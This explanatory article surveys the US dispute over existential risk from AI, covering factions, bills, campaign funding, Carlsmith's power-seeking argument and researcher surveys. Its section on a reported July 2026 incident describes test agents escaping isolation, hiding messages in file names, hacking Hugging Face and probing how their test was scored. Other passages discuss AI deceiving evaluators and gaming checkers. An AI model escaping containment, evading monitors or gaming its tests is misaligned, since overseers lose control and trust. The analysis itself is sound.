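# The public and political dispute over existential risk from AI, and the campaigns to influence it

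## What the dispute is about and who takes part in it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. For about two decades, mainly a small circle of theorists and computer scientists discussed the subject. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 brought it to wide public attention, and since 2023 it has been a subject of opinion polls, legislative debates and election campaigns. The dispute has gone furthest in the United States, where people who made their money in technology now finance campaigns on both sides.

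### Terms

The system that people fear is usually a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Some definitions are stricter. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), a guide to the factions, defines it as an AI that outperforms humans in all domains. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. The central worry is that people might be unable to correct or switch off a superintelligence that nobody has managed to align.

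A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Lawmakers need a more precise definition. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a 2026 Utah bill that covered developers whose models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and placed the heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year.

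P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will lead to human extinction or a catastrophe of similar scale. Different people's figures are seldom comparable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at 1 in 4, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has long given odds of 10 to 20 percent for AI "going bad", a figure reported in The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*. Neither estimate specifies extinction or a date.

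Bills in Congress mostly use the term "catastrophic risk" rather than "existential risk", and it sets a far lower bar. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) summarises a June 2026 draft that defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would have to contribute by helping to develop a weapon of mass destruction, by conducting a cyberattack, or by acting harmfully without meaningful human oversight. A legislator can support such a bill without holding any view on extinction.

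US federal documents now use a term almost identical to "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order requiring federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new name the meaning that AI already has in federal statute. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* explains that this meaning covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people define, so a film-recommendation engine would probably qualify. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, which under the order's definition would be a ban on all AI. According to Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?*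 (2026), the order changes no statute and puts no duty on private parties, though it gave the president's science adviser until late November to propose a new legal definition.

### Three separate questions

Participants often conflate the questions of whether the danger is real, how soon it could come, and what government should do about it, though answering one does not settle the others.

Even the most decorated researchers disagree about whether the danger is real. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Hinton and Bengio led the warnings after ChatGPT appeared, while LeCun has spent years calling them overblown, as The Standard's *Doomers and boosters* recounts.

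People also disagree about timing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 paper that discusses how superintelligent AI could lead to human extinction by the mid-2030s. The roboticist Rodney Brooks expects the dangers to build up visibly, with time to change course. An earlier essay on Schneier on Security, *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, cites him against the alarm. Someone who takes the risk seriously can still prefer to wait for better evidence before legislating if they agree with Brooks, but not if they agree with Kokotajlo.

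People's views on existential risk do not determine their views on policy. Musk has called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons, yet he founded an AI company and spent heavily to elect a president who opposes restrictions on the industry. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, co-wrote a paper that ranks superintelligence as the most precarious technology since the nuclear bomb, and he favours deterrence between states as the remedy. Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, wants slower development and a national regulator, but much of his case concerns jobs, the political power of technology companies, child safety and religious values.

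All this makes polls and votes harder to interpret. A voter who wants strict AI rules may be thinking of her electricity bill, and a senator who votes for an AI bill may be thinking of children who use chatbots.

### The positions

Journalists group the participants in different ways. The New York Times lists Musk and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, under "shifted". Texas Public Radio separates "safetyists" from "effective altruists", members of a philanthropic movement that funds much AI-safety work, although the two groups overlap heavily. Some labels, especially "doomer", are insults. More neutral terms are "AI-safety advocates", for people who take catastrophic risk seriously and so want binding rules, a slowdown or a halt, and "light-touch advocates", for people who want few rules on AI development, usually a single national standard in place of state laws. Sorting people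 by what they want done gives four positions.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity, and he wants development of the most powerful systems to stop. Sanders wants a pause on advanced development until a federal regulator exists, in addition to his permanent ban. In December 2026, a new group named Irreplaceable launched a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier development. The campaign is modelled on the nuclear-freeze movement of the 1980s. The group's director, Phil Aroneanu, told the Associated Press that a pause would give Congress time to write good legislation. His argument is more modest than Yudkowsky's, and a person could accept it while expecting developers to build superintelligence safely one day.

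Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, would keep building AI, but more slowly and under government oversight. In Congress, the proposals closest to this view include independent evaluation of frontier models, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch" for use in a breach. Opponents call Amodei a hypocrite because his company is advancing the technology he warns about. They also suspect regulatory capture, in which rules or agencies come to serve the companies they should restrain, because large firms can absorb compliance costs that small rivals cannot. Amodei's motives tell us little about whether a given rule is good, but whether it would lead to capture has to be argued bill by bill.

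Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, want AI built fast, with few rules. Andreessen's 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" listed existential risk among the enemies of progress. Within this camp, "effective accelerationists" stress what AI could do for medicine and living standards, and argue that delay would therefore also harm people. The "tech right" stresses national power, and holds that rules would let China overtake the United States. People in this camp also have money at stake, as The Standard notes. If a financial interest discredits the warnings of Anthropic's founders, it should count equally against Nvidia's reassurances.

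The fourth position is that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI is already causing. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team until 2020, is a prominent proponent. Critics in this group point to biased hiring and policing software, surveillance and badly paid data workers. Many of them want strict regulation, so they support some of the same bills as AI-safety advocates, but for different reasons. The essay on Schneier on Security also warns of distraction but adds that a civilisation ought to manage more than one problem at a time. Whether warnings about extinction draw concern away from present harms is partly a factual question that survey experiments can test. A related group regards AI as a powerful but normal technology and rejects both utopian and apocalyptic forecasts.

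People with careers in the industry hold most of these views, and colleagues at the same company can hold opposite ones. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped found the main network campaigning for light-touch regulation, but Altman said in September 2026 that he agreed with Amodei about slowing down. Gebru and Hinton both worked at Google, but they have different fears about AI.

The positions don't line up with left and right either. Bannon and Sanders, a socialist, appeared at the same Washington conference in September 2026 to call for restrictions, though only Sanders wanted an immediate pause. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Dick Durbin, a Democratic one, are co-sponsors of a bill that would make AI companies liable for the harm their systems cause. In Utah, a Republican White House helped stop a frontier-model bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator who then unseated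 a sitting senator in his party's primary. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) found that about 61 percent of states under full Republican control had enacted AI laws by 1 July, compared with 69 percent of those under full Democratic control. Most of those laws have nothing to do with extinction, so the figures show only how willing states are to regulate AI.

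### How US law and campaign money work

Congress and the states can both pass laws on AI, and the states have passed most of them. Babwah Brennen counted 109 new state AI laws in the first half of 2026. A federal law can override state laws on the same matter, which lawyers call preemption. The June 2026 draft would have put a three-year freeze on state laws about how developers build AI systems, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. A milder form, floor preemption, overrides only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, was rewriting a later House bill, the FRONTIER Act, in November to use floor preemption.

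Companies that operate nationwide dislike following many different sets of rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports an exchange on this issue at a December 2026 panel. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argued that inconsistent rules burden small firms most. Fiefia replied that states can test ideas before Congress adopts them, and that three years is "a lifetime in AI."

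In December 2025 President Trump, who cannot cancel state laws himself, ordered federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and look for ways to withhold federal money from states that keep them. Governors of both parties objected, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026).

A federal bill must pass both the House of Representatives and the Senate, and if the president vetoes it, it becomes law only if two-thirds of each chamber votes to override the veto. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, because that many senators must agree to end debate. Certain budget bills are exempt from this rule and need only a simple majority. In 2025, Republican senators tried to use one of these bills to stop states from passing AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal.

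From January 2027 Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, so they will need four Republican votes to pass an ordinary AI bill and eleven to override a veto. These thresholds favour opponents of new legislation, and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* makes this point about the side that wants light-touch regulation. That side's donors do not need a majority in Congress, because 41 reliable senators can block a bill.

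Federal law caps what a donor may give directly to a candidate for Congress. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate its spending with candidates, and it must report its donors. A 501(c)(4) group, named after a section of the tax code, is a nonprofit that may campaign on issues and generally does not have to name its donors publicly. It may also give to a super PAC, and the public record then shows the group's name but not its donors.

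Both sides fund political groups. Andreessen's firm, Brockman and others fund Leading the Future, a network that favours light regulation. It has one arm for Democrats (Think Big), one for Republicans (American Mission) and a nonprofit, Build American AI. Public First, which gets much of its money from Anthropic, backs candidates who favour regulation. It is not connected to the London polling firm of the same name.

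### Timeline

- March 2023: Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter for a six-month pause in training the most advanced systems; Musk is among thousands of signatories.
- May 2023: Altman and other heads of AI companies sign a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.
- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047, a safety bill for frontier developers. He signs a narrower law, SB 53, a year later.
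- July 2025: The US Senate votes 99–1 against a moratorium on state AI laws.
- December 2025: Trump signs his order against state AI laws.
- June 2026: Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte release the draft with the three-year freeze. Alex Bores, author of New York's AI law, loses a congressional primary in which both networks spent millions.
- July 2026: OpenAI's AI agents break into the systems of Hugging Face, a software platform.
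- September 2026: Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic with a public warning, and Amodei calls for a slower pace. On the 29th Trump and six technology executives sign a voluntary accord on safety controls and audits.
- November 2026: Democrats win both chambers of Congress.
- December 2026: Irreplaceable begins its campaign, with Congress still undecided on preemption.

### Kinds of evidence

Surveys of specialists indicate what informed people think about the danger, but they do not measure the danger itself. The public statements of executives and staff are easy to collect and compare with what their companies do, though researchers cannot observe what these people privately believe. Polls record whether people agree with a statement as worded, but are much worse at measuring salience, or how much an issue affects people's votes. In a survey experiment, researchers show different messages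 to randomly chosen groups, so they can attribute differences in the answers to the messages. The experiment does not necessarily show whether an effect lasts for months.

Studies of lobbying and histories of particular bills can show who asked for what and which text survived, but they seldom show which pressure was decisive. Campaign-finance filings give precise information about super PACs but little about nonprofits. Election results may be the hardest evidence to interpret, because a network can raise its success rate by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. Of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future supported in 2026, 41 won, but NDTV Profit notes that many of them were running in safe seats.

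## The arguments over whether AI could overpower humanity

The usual case that AI could overpower humanity has four premises:

1. AI systems will come to exceed humans in the abilities that confer power, such as scientific research, hacking, strategy and persuasion.
2. Training does not reliably give a system the goals its developers intend.
3. Most goals give a capable system reasons to gain resources and resist shutdown.
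4. People will fail to notice or correct the problem in time.

In this argument, saying that an AI has a goal means only that its actions steer towards some outcome, as a chess program's moves steer towards checkmate. The argument doesn't depend on the AI being conscious or hating anyone.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) examines the case in detail in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI-safety research. He distinguishes the danger from an ordinary industrial accident such as nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not resist the clean-up crew, whereas a capable system with the wrong goals might. He is less persuaded by a popular analogy, which says that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, and that people should therefore be wary of building something more intelligent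 than themselves. He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice, and that chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved, while people can shape the AI they build. Superior intelligence alone therefore does not establish the conclusion, and the argument depends heavily on its other premises.

Some critics reject the whole framing. Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry imposed the extinction story on everyone else. But that is a claim about where the story came from, and its premises could be true no matter who benefits from them.

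### Intelligence and power

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, rejects the idea of intelligence he finds in the first premise. In September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) because he considers debates with an audience vote a spectator sport, and repeated that he finds most doom scenarios "preposterous". Alexander replied with his own open letter, which quotes and answers Pinker's argument about intelligence.

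Pinker complains that AI-safety advocates treat intelligence as a scale of power that runs from animals through dull and smart humans to AI and finally omniscience. He thinks of an intelligent system as "a mechanism which is good at solving some problems but not others". He argues that such a system also depends on knowledge of the world, which it can get only by observation and experiment, however fast it thinks.

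Alexander says his case needs no theory of intelligence. He argues that GPT-6 is plainly more capable than GPT-3, that the same methods will produce its successors, and that nobody has given a compelling reason why progress should stop just short of human level. He adds that Pinker has doubted this trend before. In 2022 the two men joined a dispute over the failures of language models, which could not say how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and then another. Pinker guessed that larger models would keep failing in such ways, and GPT-4 proved him wrong. Pinker has since conceded that he underestimated how capable language models would become, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on his letter.

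Alexander also cites statistical evidence that abilities rise together. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and studies have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. In AI, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that a single factor explains about 80 percent of the variance in models' scores on tests ranging from grammar to software engineering. Alexander accepts that today's systems beat people at some tasks and lose to them at others, but he argues that if the systems keep improving, they will eventually pass people even at the tasks they are relatively bad at. He cites a joke paper by Garfinkel and colleagues in response to the complaint that intelligence has too many dimensions to rank. The paper "proves" that no machine can be larger than a human, because size has many dimensions too. Having many dimensions can make close comparisons debatable,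 such as whether a snake is bigger than a dog, but a cruise ship is clearly bigger than either.

Alexander has the better argument on whether "more intelligent than humans" means anything, but his statistics are weaker evidence about power than he suggests. The 80 percent figure describes test scores, and a high score on a software benchmark does not show how much influence a system could gain over an economy or an army. He also says little there about Pinker's other point, that knowledge requires observation. Carlsmith accepts a version of that point, since an AI might need laboratories, workers and physical experiments to develop new weapons or materials, all of which take time. The writer Richard Hanania discussed a related doubt with Pinker in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, which is that intelligence may have diminishing returns.

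But Carlsmith's version of the premise requires only that AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer significant power, not that they be omniscient. Hacking and persuasion, for example, require less laboratory work than weapons research. Pinker's argument is strong against scenarios in which an AI invents unstoppable technology just by thinking for an afternoon, but much weaker against those in which AI systems accumulate advantages more slowly.

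Yann LeCun has a narrower technical objection. The French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026 that he still considers large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that systems that learn mainly by predicting text lack a working model of the physical world and cannot plan well in it. The models' recent successes in mathematics and programming don't refute him, because those fields consist largely of symbols. If he is right, the danger is further off than people at the AI companies believe. It could still be real, because LeCun himself is trying to build more capable systems by other methods, and Carlsmith's argument does not depend on language models.

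Some sceptics barely contest the first premise. In Mounk's interview *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, the Stanford lecturer defends the view that extinction by AI is about as pressing a worry as an alien landing. Yet Mounk notes that Kaplan has also argued that machines may already have reached something like general intelligence.

### What training produces

Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting it repeatedly until its behaviour scores well on some measure, rather than by writing its goals into it directly. Carlsmith worries that this selects for the measured behaviour but leaves developers without understanding or direct control of the objectives behind it. Different objectives can produce the same good score. For example, a model that is rewarded whenever an automatic checker accepts its answer may come to aim at correct answers or at satisfying the checker, and its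 behaviour would look the same in either case until it met a checker it could fool.

The best-known illustration is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that is told to make paperclips and turns everything, including people, into them. Pinker gives it as his first example of a preposterous scenario. According to IT之家's account of his argument, the scenario rests on confusing intelligence with a drive to dominate, and it assumes a system that pursues one goal madly. Another objection is that an AI clever enough to outwit humanity would surely understand that nobody wanted everything turned into paperclips.

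However, understanding what people want is different from acting on it. Carlsmith gives the example of a program whose goal is to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent will make it better at losing, but it will not start trying to win once it understands that people usually prefer winning. The example supports the conclusion that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals, but it does not show that real training will produce bad ones.

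A more practical objection is that developers can test their systems, find dangerous tendencies and train them away. This is harder to answer than the objection about paperclips. Carlsmith thinks that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and he expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release. A system also doesn't need perfect goals as long as it behaves acceptably in the situations it actually meets, and its developers partly control which situations those are.

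AI-safety advocates reply that a system might behave well because it can tell it is being tested. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which breaks Carlsmith's premises into claims that researchers can check, lists as one precondition that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use. The "race" ending of *AI 2027* depends on this kind of deception. The AI cures diseases and ends poverty, waits until "it looks like alignment was solved", and in mid-2030 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker (2026) quotes the passage at length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* to show how far-fetched he finds it.

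Carlsmith considers deception possible but calls it a fairly specific behaviour. The system would have to care about what happens after its release, expect to gain from release, and escape detection by people who are looking for deception. But he does not think the premise depends on deception. A company might misjudge a system it has tested, or release it despite knowing the risk, because the system is profitable and a rival is about to release one too. Better tests would make misjudgement less likely but would do little about the pressure from rivals.

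### Why a system would seek power

The third premise explains why a system with slightly wrong goals might be dangerous rather than merely useless. It relies on an idea that AI-safety advocates call instrumental convergence, which is that very different goals share some useful intermediate steps. Whatever a system is trying to do, it can usually do more of it with extra money, computing power and access, and it can do none of it after someone switches it off. On this account, the system seeks power as a means to its goal.

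Pinker has mocked the assumption that "an intelligent tool will develop an alpha-male lust for domination". In 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the objection on biological grounds, arguing that humans and other social animals compete for rank because evolution favoured ancestors who did so, and that a machine has no such ancestors. Commenters in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, a thread on the web forum LessWrong, protested that Pinker had missed instrumental convergence, which does not depend on any such lust.

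The commenters are right as a point of logic, and the evolutionary argument doesn't affect the premise. But instrumental convergence applies only to systems that make plans, understand what power over people would do for those plans, and have goals that extend far enough into the future for the effort to be worthwhile. A model that answers a question and stops has no use for a bank account. In 2021 Carlsmith gave a 20 percent chance that there would be no strong incentive to build such planning systems even once they became feasible, because collections of specialised tools might do the work as well.

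Companies clearly want AI systems that plan. Singal's *Will AI Kill You?* describes programmers who now mostly supervise AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. It also describes agents that create other agents to help them. The argument that AI could take over depends on a separate question, whether these systems have goals that outlast a single task.

An AI system might also seek power without being willing to kill for it. Carlsmith allows that developers might remove the more egregious tendencies, such as directly harming people, while milder forms of power-seeking remain. A system could gain a great deal of influence peacefully by selling goods and services that people want.

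### Whether people would stop it

Even a system that seeks power has to get past the people who would try to stop it. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, relies heavily on this point. They distinguish what a model can do from how much society relies on it. Organisations change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factories needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar lag with AI, during which people can keep control through familiar engineering methods such as restricting a system's permissions, monitoring and auditing it, and installing automatic cut-offs. They think a system would have to prove itself in minor roles before anyone let it run something important.

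Pinker proposes a similar remedy. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, and he wants careful safety engineering backed by independent oversight, accountability and human control.

Carlsmith again agrees in part. He thinks it plausible that AI systems will steal money or seize infrastructure, and that people will respond by containing the damage, recalling products, passing laws and perhaps banning some systems. People have held back from technologies before. Nuclear accidents contributed to a decline of nuclear power in some countries, and people have refrained from cloning humans, mainly for ethical reasons. But he argues that this process might fail. Capabilities could rise too fast for anyone to learn from the early failures, particularly if AI takes over much of AI research. Safe methods may be more expensive or reduce performance, which would put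 cautious developers at a disadvantage. And a system with long-term goals might behave well for years after its release because misbehaving was not yet worth the risk of being caught.

The argument from slow adoption is strong for hospitals, banks and government departments. It is weaker for the companies that build AI, because a system can do harm from its developer's own computers before any customer adopts it. Existing safety engineering methods help only if these companies use them, which is harder to count on if the companies are reckless. Pinker has admitted that he did not foresee how recklessly they would release their products, and he finds it ironic that many of the people driving the race come from circles that had long warned about the risks.

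The two open letters differ more in tone than in policy. Robbins (2026) observes in a satirical post, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, that both men think AI is dangerous and want it regulated but not banned. Alexander also favours an international agreement to slow development, which makes much more sense for someone who thinks extinction is a serious possibility.

### Losing control without a takeover

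In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a route to the same outcome that needs no treacherous AI and no sudden leap in ability. They argue that economies and states serve people reasonably well partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. The other reason is that economies and states have always needed human workers and human thought, so institutions that ruin their people eventually ruin themselves. This second safeguard is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

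People have influence over companies and governments because they do most of the producing and buying in the economy, and AI could remove that influence. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of economic output, and about 60 percent of output has gone to pay for labour for over a century. If AI became cheaper and better than people at most work, firms that kept humans in charge of decisions would fall behind firms that didn't. As wages shrank, households would have less to spend, and production would respond less to what they want. A government that raised most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens. Companies that profited from the change would use their money to influence policy and opinion, which would make the change harder to reverse.

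Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people live well, perhaps on investments or a basic income, while the economy grows quickly and a shrinking share of it involves them. In the more severe outcome, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people cannot afford necessities. Even the milder outcome counts as existential risk if the loss of control is permanent.

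The argument does not rely on most of the assumptions that sceptics attack. It would hold even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked. Pinker's objections to the idea of scheming machines therefore don't apply to it, and the paper emphasises that even a perfect technical solution to alignment would not remove the risk.

The argument that humans could gradually lose power to AI has its own weak points. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, objects that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. Slow adoption would also help more here than against a sudden takeover, because people would have decades to see wages fall and vote for change. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pressures to weaken that response, because culture and politics would be changing along with the economy. The least certain step is the claim that people who lose economic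 power would also lose political power. Even brutal rulers have needed people to work and fight for them, so history offers no example of a state that did not, which makes the claim as hard to confirm as to refute. Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome if they are right.

### A worked example

Carlsmith estimated the probability of each step of his argument, assuming the earlier steps had come true. Multiplying these figures gives the probability that every step comes true. The table compares his 2021 figures with those of an imaginary sceptic who disagrees with him only about how hard it is to build safe systems and whether serious failures would grow into a total loss of control.

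| By 2070, given the steps above | Carlsmith | Sceptic on two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Building powerful AI systems that plan becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 10% |
| Some seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% |
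| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 10% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% |
| **All six together** | **about 5%** | **about 0.3%** |

The sceptic's two changes each divide the result by four, so together they lower it from roughly 5 percent to 0.3 percent. A pessimist who raised the same two figures to 80 percent would get about 21 percent. None of these people needs to hold an extreme view about any single step. Carlsmith got a similarly wide range, from about 1 percent to about 40 percent, when he tried low and high values throughout.

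Someone who thinks the first two steps are now certain would replace Carlsmith's 65 and 80 percent with 100, and his other figures would then give an overall estimate of about 10 percent. Carlsmith raised his own overall estimate to more than 10 percent in May 2022, without publishing new figures for the separate steps.

Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reproduces remarks in which Pinker accused people who worry about extinction of building chains of abstract reasoning out of "one dubious assumption after another". Robbins quotes Pinker's later description of Alexander's probabilities, which have ranged from one in five to one in three, as "moods with decimal points". Carlsmith comes close to conceding this about his own central estimate, which he writes moves between 1 and 10 percent depending partly on his mood. He also notes that most of the people he discusses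 the subject with are friends and colleagues who already worry about it, and that very specific visions of the future are usually wrong.

This calculation is open to bias in both directions, however. A long chain of steps tends to produce a low estimate, because people hesitate to give any step a probability near 100 percent and struggle to imagine how much their views would change if the earlier steps had happened. A catastrophe could also happen without one of the steps, so the product is a lower bound on the probability of disasters of this kind. Carlsmith checked for the first problem by reducing the argument to three steps and again got about 5 percent, although he was used to his earlier figures by then and may have steered towards them.

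So the 5 percent deserves little weight as a forecast. The calculation is more useful for finding where people disagree. Two people whose totals are 0.3 and 5 percent may discover that they agree about most of the steps and differ over how well training works, which researchers can investigate. Surveys that ask wider groups of specialists for a single number are separate evidence.

### The Hugging Face break-in

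The argument had long relied on thought experiments, but in July 2026 a real case emerged. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of about 1,200 of its agents, which were supposedly isolated from one another. Between 11 and 13 July, some of them escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They also hacked some of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. By Singal's account, OpenAI had noticed nothing until Hugging Face informed it.

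METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, published an investigation on 26 August. It found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 agents joined the attack. Some messages were written as file names, including one in which an agent told another to go ahead if it accepted "permadeath", a video-game term for a death that cannot be undone. In Mounk's summary, the agents went looking for solutions to their test problems, but METR concluded that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the test was scored, and that stealing the answers mattered less.

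The case is relevant to all four premises, but to some more than others. It is good evidence that AI agents can already hack a real company and coordinate in ways their developer did not anticipate. Hacking is one of the abilities that confer power, but the break-in is much weaker evidence about whether AI could outdo people at military strategy or run an economy.

The incident also fits the worry about training. OpenAI wanted agents that would do well on a test within its limits, but the agents treated those limits as obstacles. A sceptic can fairly answer that this was a hacking test, where breaking into computers was the skill being examined, and that the agents were carrying out the assigned task overzealously rather than pursuing an alien goal. AI-safety advocates will say that this kind of overzealousness is exactly what they have been warning about, and Singal himself calls the incident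 a low-stakes example of the paperclip problem.

The evidence on power-seeking is the most ambiguous. The agents gained access to other people's systems as a means to an end, as instrumental convergence predicts. But the message about permadeath seems to conflict with the idea that each system will fight for its own survival. The two can be reconciled, since an agent loses little by being deleted if its fellow agents will carry on with the task. But because the theory is compatible with both self-preservation and self-sacrifice, observing either gives it only modest support. The incident also does not establish that the agents had aims that would have persisted after the test, which a takeover would require.

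Human control worked badly at first in the incident and better later. The isolation failed, and OpenAI found out from the victim. It then contained the agents, investigated, let outsiders examine some of what had happened, and in September held back its newest model over safety concerns. Carlsmith's account of how people might correct early failures anticipated a similar sequence. He also warned that failures might continue while society watched them get worse, and Singal reports that hacks continued steadily after July, most of them by OpenAI's models. The damage was far below the trillion dollars that Carlsmith's fourth step requires, so the incident doesn't show whether people would cope with a failure on that scale.

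Better access to the evidence might settle some of this dispute, especially whether the agents' behaviour came from the particular test or from a more general disposition. OpenAI tightly limited what METR could examine, so outsiders still depend largely on the company's own account to answer that question.

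## What specialists estimate when asked

The newest large survey of AI researchers, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but the researchers answered it in December 2024. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run these surveys since 2016. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, the project wrote to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10 percent, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

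Respondents gave a median probability of 10 percent, and a mean of 18.3 percent, that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Across the three versions of the question that AI Impacts used, 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that a quarter of the answers were at or below 1 percent and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. He is right that the estimates vary widely, but even a 1 percent chance of extinction would be an extraordinary risk to accept from a technology.

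The mean is much higher than the median because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. If five researchers answered 1, 1, 10, 25 and 55 percent, the median would be 10 and the mean about 18, much as in the survey. The median better represents a typical respondent, but it does not show how worried the most worried quarter are.

### How wording changes the answer

Campaigners quoted AI Impacts' previous survey, from October 2023, for almost three years. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) reported its answers from 2,778 researchers, about 15 percent of those invited. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, every respondent who finished the survey answered two of four questions about extinction or something like it. One was about the overall long-run value of AI, with "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)" as the worst category.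 The other three were more directly about extinction.

Three of the four questions had a median answer of 5 percent, and the fourth had a median of 10 percent. The general question, reproduced in full in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), asked how likely AI advances were to lead to extinction or to "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. A second version added a 100-year limit, and its median was also 5 percent. The question with the 10 percent median asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI.

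That last result is odd, because extinction from losing control of AI cannot be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general, which includes it. Different people answered the two versions, and the explicit mention of losing control may have made the danger easier to picture. AI Impacts argues that the similar medians make the finding robust, which is fair if the claim is only that a typical respondent gives at least 5 percent. Little can be concluded from the difference between 5 and 10 percent.

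The same caution applies to comparing the two surveys. Researchers may well have become more worried, but not twice as worried. On the general question, the median rose from 5 to 10 percent, but the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. In 2023, between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance, depending on the question. In 2024, 51 percent did so across the three versions, so the median only just reached 10 percent.

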